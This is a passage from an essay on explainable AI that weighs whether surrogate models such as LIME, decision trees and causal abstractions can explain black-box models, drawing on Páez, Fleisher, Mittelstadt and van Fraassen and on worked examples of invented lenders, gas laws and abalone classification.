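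Queries can also provide evidence against a claim about internals. If a simple linear map connected two models' internal states and the directions that determine their answers, their attributions would be proportional. Low attribution fidelity therefore rules out a close connection of this kind, but high fidelity would not prove that one exists. Armstrong and colleagues' maps can't provide that proof, because fitting one requires the target's activations.

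Even the tests that need only queries depend on what the provider reveals. Chlenski and colleagues left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because they found no log-probabilities available for those models. Users on OpenAI's forum have since reported getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and 5.2 with reasoning and structured outputs turned off (*GPT-5.1/5.2*), and from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off (*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*). If they are right, an auditor could test these models only in a mode that many customers don't use. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) presents a method meant to work from text alone. Asking a model to state its probabilities is no substitute, because the numbers it writes need not match the ones it computes (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable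 Scientific Inference?*, 2026).

Michaelov and colleagues also point out that a closed product may include hidden instructions, filters and other software, so an outsider can't tell whether the language model itself caused a response. They add that providers change their models, sometimes without notice. Chlenski and colleagues saw the effect of this in Gemini, which gave identical results in all five repeat runs, but its attributions had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier. A stand-in that passed a test would need testing again after the closed model changed, and its users might not know when that happened.

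## Whether an approximation can explain: the philosophical positions

Nearly every surrogate is false somewhere, yet people have learned true things from some of them. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such surrogates count as explanations. Some reserve the word "explanation" for true statements, while others allow useful falsehoods. Still others care mainly about whether a surrogate correctly predicts what the black box would do if something changed.

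### Surrogates as scientific models

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates with the simplified models that scientists use. Their argument has four steps:

1. A surrogate, like a scientific model, predicts well within some domain and badly outside it.
2. People can rely on such a model only if they know where its domain ends.
3. People who receive surrogates as explanations usually don't know this, and developers seldom test or describe the limits.
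4. So a surrogate offered to them as an explanation is likely to mislead.

Their main example is Newtonian physics, which is too inaccurate for GPS satellites unless designers also account for general relativity. General relativity and quantum physics also become inaccurate outside their own domains, and physicists are still looking for a theory that is accurate at every scale. The first step of the argument is therefore not a criticism of surrogates in particular. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote the statistician George Box's maxim, "All models are wrong, but some are useful." They object to calling a surrogate an explanation, because the word suggests reliable knowledge of how the black box works.

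They also borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A positive analogy is a property of the model known to match the thing modelled, a negative analogy is one known not to match, and a neutral analogy is one that might or might not. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations of 1952, the membrane's capacitance was a positive analogy, and the four particles that let potassium through were a neutral one. Later research found that the potassium channel does have four subunits, which is a positive analogy, but that they don't move across the membrane, which is a negative one. Hodgkin and Huxley had warned their readers not to believe in the particles. Someone who receives a surrogate's list of reasons rarely gets such a warning, and will probably take every item as a positive analogy.

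Mittelstadt and colleagues say surrogates can explain a model, provided their limits are "clearly documented and understood by recipients". An expert who knows those limits may learn more from a surrogate than from an explanation of one decision, because the expert can use the surrogate as a "do it yourself kit" for answering what-if questions.

The condition is too weak if the documentation covers only existing cases. Suppose the first invented lender publishes its postcode rule, along with the fact that the rule matches the real model for 950 of 1,000 applicants and a description of the 50 exceptions. A refused applicant would know exactly where the rule fails and would still be wrong to think that moving house would help. Mittelstadt and colleagues can reply that a surrogate's domain is the range over which it answers what-if questions correctly, in which case the postcode rule has no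 domain.

The linear surrogate for the second invented lender does have one. That lender's score was income minus debts² / 20, in thousands of dollars, and the surrogate gave an applicant who owed $20,000 two points for each $1,000 she paid off. If she pays off *d* thousand dollars, the surrogate overstates her new score by *d*² / 20 points. A note could say that the surrogate is accurate to within one point for repayments of up to about $4,400. She needs 15 more points, and the surrogate predicts that paying off $7,500 is enough. The note would let her know not to trust that prediction, because $7,500 is outside the stated range.

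### Páez on truth and understanding

The philosopher Andrés Páez accepts the comparison with scientific models but thinks it counts in favour of surrogates. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, begins from the traditional requirement that both an explanation and the statement it explains be true, which philosophers call factivity. Without this requirement, Ptolemy's astronomy would count as having explained the motions of the planets. Páez argues that stating a true explanation of an output requires access to either the inner workings that produced it or its complete causal or probabilistic context, and that nobody has this access with an opaque model. The model's outputs therefore have no explanation in the traditional sense, and a surrogate can't supply one.

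Páez thinks surrogates can still provide understanding, because understanding doesn't require every detail to be true. Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, Páez asks only that a model be "true enough" for its purpose. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but passengers understand the network better with it. A person can also understand something without being able to explain it. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may see why a planet sometimes appears to move backwards but be unable to put the reason into words.

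Many philosophers accept that falsehoods can contribute to understanding a whole subject, but not to understanding why a particular thing happened. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the real cause was faulty wiring, doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse. The man is wrong about the cause of the fire, whereas the engineer is wrong only about effects far too small to matter to a bridge.

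Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher reject the claim that neural networks can't be explained. According to Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, they hold that complexity never makes a thing unexplainable. To explain why a network labelled an image as it did, one could list every weight in the network and every value in the image, and derive the label from them. The derivation would be extremely long, but it would have the form Hempel required of an explanation.

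One of Páez's replies is that nobody can verify which weights the network is using, because many different settings would be equally accurate. This is wrong for networks whose owners can inspect them, since the owner can read the weights after training even if the training data may not determine them. Another reply is that Hempel's laws have to be general, whereas a list of weights describes a single object. That is a better point, though Erasmus and colleagues could count the weights among the particular facts and look for the laws in the physics of the computer. Páez's most convincing reply is that nobody could relate the weights to recognisable features of the image. Every step of the derivation might be true without making the label any easier to understand.

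The stroke audits count against the other half of Páez's argument, that a true explanation needs access to the inner workings. Using only queries, the auditor reported that a model's predictions dropped for everyone older than 78. The report was true and identified something that changed the output. It was far from a complete explanation, but on David Lewis's account any true information about causal history explains to some extent. Páez's argument therefore rules out complete explanations of opaque models but not partial ones.

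### Toy surrogate models

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez applies his view to global surrogates that non-experts can follow, such as short rule lists and small decision trees. He compares them to the toy models of science, which are extremely simple and often far from accurate. He holds that understanding a black box means being able to use it successfully, for example by predicting its outputs, working out how to change them, or finding its faults. A toy surrogate is good if it helps people do this. It has to approximate the black box reasonably well, and its builders have to test it with the people who will use it.

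One of his examples is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues fitted to a random forest. The forest sorted patients into high and low risk of type 2 diabetes. In a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. (His other two main examples, a stroke score and a checklist for releasing defendants before trial, fit less well. Their developers trained them on data about patients and defendants, as rivals to black boxes, so they are closer to the readable replacements that Rudin recommends.)

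Such a study can show that people are able to read a tree, but it shows that they understand the forest only if someone checks their answers against the forest. Páez writes that each path through a tree is a counterfactual case, but the path is only certain to be correct about the tree. For example, everybody would pass a test on what the one-line postcode rule predicts, but the rule would lead them to wrong answers about what the lender would do if an applicant moved. Páez can accept this because he defines understanding as success with the target model. His account, like a causal one, therefore requires correct answers about what the black box would do.

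Páez also suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree to decide which habits to change, since lower cholesterol and less tobacco affect how it classifies them. This requires a further inference, from how the forest classifies patients to what affects the disease. In the simulated hospital data discussed earlier, a model relied heavily on insulin prescriptions even though they had no effect on kidney disease. Páez grants that toy surrogates provide only correlations, which researchers would still have to investigate.

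### The defence from idealization

An idealization is a deliberate falsehood that makes a model simpler or more useful. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses idealization to answer the critics who say that surrogates only rationalise a decision, among them Rudin and Babic and colleagues. He states their objection as follows:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the black box.
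2. A surrogate matches the black box imperfectly.
3. If both of these are true, the surrogate probably doesn't provide much understanding.
4. So surrogates don't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because some of the best models in science have both defects. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. The model behind it treats molecules as taking up almost no space and never attracting each other. Real molecules do both, and the van der Waals equation corrects for this with two extra constants, *a* for attraction and *b* for size:

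(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar and the corrected equation gives 0.994. In a half-litre container at the same temperature, they give 49.9 and 40.0 bar. Someone who knows only the ideal gas law understands a good deal about gases, provided they don't apply it to very dense ones.

Fleisher's other example is a model that is further from the truth. A vampire bat that fails to feed at night may get regurgitated blood from another bat. Biologists use a model to explain how this sharing could evolve. In the model, pairs of bats repeatedly choose whether to help each other, and the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. No real bat population is infinite or asexual, but these false assumptions remove the effects of chance and sexual reproduction, which makes the advantage of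 returning favours easier to see.

Fleisher draws three benefits of idealization from such cases and argues that LIME has them all. Its linear model is simple enough to follow. It greys out parts of an image to signal that they made no important difference. It considers only small changes to the input, and so concentrates on the changes people are most likely to make. These benefits don't guarantee that a particular LIME list of features is a good explanation. Fleisher defines an explanation as information about causal patterns in Woodward's sense, so the list has to be right about which features affect the output. He accepts that current methods often disagree with each other and that successful uses may be rare, and argues only that surrogates are not bound to fail.

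The comparison with idealizations in physics is weakest for the features that LIME leaves out. A physicist who reads that gas molecules don't attract each other knows that this is false and takes it to mean that attraction can be ignored here. Someone reading a LIME list can't assume that a missing feature can be ignored. LIME may have dropped it to stay within its limit of K features, or because another feature is enough to produce the same output, as in a spam filter that reacts to either of two words.

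Fleisher answers such doubts by arguing that trust in surrogates, as in scientific models, should come from successful predictions. Predictions are often easier to test for surrogates than for models of bats or gases, because anyone who can run the black box can alter a greyed-out patch of an image and see whether the output changes.

Páez objects for a different reason: toy surrogates are not idealizations of either standard kind. Galilean idealizations are temporary simplifications, which scientists remove as their computers and mathematics improve. Removing all the simplifications from a surrogate would just leave the black box. Aristotelian idealizations leave out everything except the true causes that made a difference. Páez thinks surrogates can't do this, because many equally accurate surrogates use different features and there is no "known ground truth" to decide between them.

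This last step doesn't follow when people can run the black box, because its responses are the ground truth. If two surrogates fit the same records but rely on different features, they will give different outputs for some altered input, and running the black box on that input will show which is wrong there. Surrogates that give the same output for every possible input, like the exact decision trees for random forests, describe the same dependence of the output on the inputs. Páez's objection is much stronger for COMPAS, because journalists couldn't run it on altered defendant records.

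### When a falsehood is harmless

Like Fleisher, Sullivan (2024) replies to Rudin in *SIDEs* that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth. But some distortions deceive, and *SIDEs* concludes that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations are prone to "idealization failure". So calling a surrogate an idealization doesn't settle whether it explains.

A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution included a harmful distortion. To save computing time, its builders assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the builders later removed the limit. The limit might have been acceptable for estimating pollution right beside a road, but they were using the model to decide who was responsible.

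This suggests testing any falsehood in a model by correcting it and seeing whether the answer to the question changes. The table shows this test applied to the gas and the two invented lenders.

| Question | False assumption | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the pressure of the gas in 25 litres? | Molecules have no size or attraction | 0.4% lower |
| What is its pressure in half a litre? | Molecules have no size or attraction | 20% lower |
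| Would the second lender's applicant gain more by earning $1,000 or by paying off $1,000? | Every $1,000 of debt counts the same | None: paying off debt is still better |
| How much debt must she pay off to pass? | Every $1,000 of debt counts the same | $10,000 instead of $7,500 |
| Would moving house get the first lender's applicant approved? | The lender uses postcodes | No instead of yes |

Whether a surrogate is a good or bad idealization depends on what it is for, because the same falsehood can be harmless for one question and serious for another. According to *Idealization and Explainable AI*, certain idealizations also suit a particular black box and a particular audience. A developer who wants to know whether an image classifier relies on the background can ignore the errors in LIME's weights, but those errors matter to an applicant deciding how much debt to pay off.

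The postcode rule fails for a simpler reason. The applicant wants to know what the lender's decision depended on, and the rule is false about that, so if she believed it she would have the wrong cause, like the man who blames vandals.

The test can be applied only when someone knows the correct answer to the question at hand. For example, it is still unclear how much correcting ProPublica's broad age bands would change the estimate for race.

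### Getting interventions right

Causal accounts define explanation by this test. Woodward holds that to explain an outcome is to show how it depends on things that could have been different. On this view, a surrogate explains a black box to the extent that it correctly predicts the results of interventions, even if it is false in other ways. Explanation is therefore a matter of degree. When every postcode flag flips, the first lender's surrogate is correct for 5% of applicants, while an exact decision tree is correct for every possible change to the inputs of the forest it reproduces.

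In science, *Learning from learning machines* (2021) similarly calls for "counterfactually-validated" surrogate models, which researchers could use to discover what an AI model has learned from data.

Interventions on inputs can't show how a black box gets from input to output. Causal abstraction extends the test to the steps in between. One model is a causal abstraction of another if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the more detailed model, and matching interventions have matching results. In symbols, let τ translate states of the detailed model into states of the simple one. Then for every intervention *i* on the simple model, and the matching intervention *i*′ on the detailed one:

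τ(detailed model after *i*′) = simple model after *i*

Suppose a black box adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c. Surrogate A does the same, while surrogate B computes b + c and then adds a. All three give the right sum for every input, so queries can't distinguish them. But suppose we run each one on (1, 2, 3) and replace its first result with the one it computes for (4, 5, 7). The black box and A then use 4 + 5 = 9 and output 9 + 3 = 12, whereas B uses 5 + 7 = 12 and outputs 1 + 12 = 13. So B is wrong if its first step is supposed to correspond to the black box's first step.

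The Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku had this form. The simple model maps a city to its state and the state to its capital, and it correctly predicts the effect of swapping Texas for California in the middle step.

A serious objection to causal abstraction is that if researchers may use any translation τ, however complicated, they can find one that makes a black box appear to follow almost any steps that lead to the same outputs. The usual reply is to allow only simple translations, fix them in advance, and test them on new inputs. The experiments on Haiku only partly met this standard, because the researchers usually chose which layers to report after seeing the results.

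Páez also argues that intervening on a model's inputs and watching the outputs yields only weak generalisations, and that real counterfactual reasoning depends on knowing how the model works. The stroke audits partly support him, since some of the auditor's reports described things that weren't in the model. But the same auditor, also working from queries, wrote surrogates that closely matched the models' outputs for thousands of real patients, so enough well-chosen queries can evidently support a general rule.

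Craver would add that even perfect predictions about interventions don't explain why the dependence holds, as he argued about the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. A defender of the causal account can agree but reply that the mechanism explains more only because it answers more what-if questions, such as what would happen if a sodium channel's chain were cut.

### Fitting every observation

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose a standard that involves no claims about hidden workings. They take it from constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science that Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. Van Fraassen held that a theory has to be empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with everything observable, but doesn't have to be true about things nobody can observe. In his view, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing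 to work with it.

Applied to surrogates, the argument is that people can have a good theory of a black box without claiming access to its "true reasoning". The surrogate must agree with the black box on every recorded observation, and its builders must revise it whenever a new observation contradicts it. They must also document how they built it, so that others can check. This standard is much stricter than the usual practice of accepting a surrogate with 90% or 95% fidelity. It is also more modest, because it guarantees nothing about untried inputs.

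Müller and colleagues tested the idea on a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three classes by age. Their algorithm handles each animal as follows:

1. Run the network on the animal's seven measurements and record the class.
2. Use LIME to pick up to three measurements that counted most in favour of that class.
3. Look for a "box", meaning a range for each of those measurements, that contains the animal and carries the same class.
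4. If there isn't one, stretch an existing box, add a new one, or break up a box that gave the wrong class.

After 4,177 animals, the surrogate had only 20 boxes and agreed with the network on every animal. Just 187 animals (4.5%) had required a revision, and the rest fitted the existing boxes.

A surrogate can easily agree with every record if it can be any length. A table listing the 4,177 animals with their classes would be as adequate as the boxes. Müller and colleagues prefer the boxes because they are shorter and easier to use, and van Fraassen allows such practical preferences. But we can't tell from their usefulness which of two adequate surrogates is right about a new case.

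The postcode rule for the first invented lender is wrong about 50 of the 1,000 applicants, so it fails the new standard. If the builder lists those 50 as exceptions, by application number, the rule fits all 1,000 records but is still wrong about what would happen to the other 950 if their flags changed. The revised rule would fail the standard only if someone ran the lender's model on altered applications and added the results to the record.

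Müller and colleagues recognise that surrogates with perfect fidelity can work in different ways. They recommend recording more than the outputs, so they include LIME's choice of measurements. This leaves fewer adequate surrogates but makes the surrogate depend on LIME's settings. To find the right box for a new abalone, the user must run LIME, which queries the network on 5,000 altered copies.

Whether a model's workings are hidden also depends on who is studying it. Van Fraassen was cautious about things that nobody can observe, but the owner of a network can observe every activation inside it. If those activations are included in the data, an adequate surrogate has to fit them too, which brings it closer to being mechanistically faithful. Journalists studying COMPAS cannot see its workings, whereas Anthropic can observe Claude's, though they are difficult to interpret.

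Van Fraassen also had a theory of explanation, which Müller and colleagues think could guide how people get answers from such a surrogate. As Naik and Turán (2020) describe it in *Explanation from Specification*, an explanation answers "why this rather than the alternatives?", and the context determines what kind of reason is relevant. One person may want a cause and another a justification. A standard objection is that van Fraassen never specified what may count as relevant, so a bad reason could pass as an explanation if the context allowed it. For US credit decisions, Regulation B specifies the relevant reasons, which are the factors the lender actually scored.

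### Disagreements about words and about users

Part of the dispute between Páez and Fleisher is about the word "explanation". When LIME highlights snow in a photograph of a husky, the linear model that produced the highlighting is false, but a person can correctly infer from it that the classifier labeled the husky a wolf because of the snow. Páez requires the surrogate itself to be true and concludes that it is not an explanation. Fleisher uses "explanation" for the information about causes that the surrogate helps to convey. They could agree on everything that happened in the experiment and on what the students learned. Rudin's proposal to call surrogates "summaries" is also partly about words, although a different label might make people more careful.

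Other disagreements, including one about new cases, affect what a user can justifiably conclude. A constructive empiricist who accepts a surrogate expects to keep using it, but commits only to revising it when it fails. That may suit an auditor who keeps a record of a model over several years, but an applicant about to spend $7,500 based on the surrogate needs it to be right about an application the lender has never seen.

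All five positions can agree that a surrogate giving the same answer as a model is not enough to show that the model takes the same internal steps. If a surrogate identifies Texas before answering "Austin", and Haiku also answers "Austin", that doesn't justify saying that Haiku identifies Texas first. Only causal abstraction specifies what further evidence would.

Páez and Fleisher also disagree about how much a person can learn from a local surrogate alone. Páez thinks that people need some grasp of the whole model before they can reason about one decision, and that methods like LIME can't provide it. Fleisher thinks a LIME list can be enough if it is accurate about the small changes that matter to the person. An experiment could help settle this by giving some people a local list of weights and others a small global tree, asking both groups to predict what the black box would do with altered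 inputs, and scoring their answers against its actual outputs. The pilot study of LIMETREE was close to this design, and people did better with trees than with LIME's weights, but both methods were local and only eight people took part.
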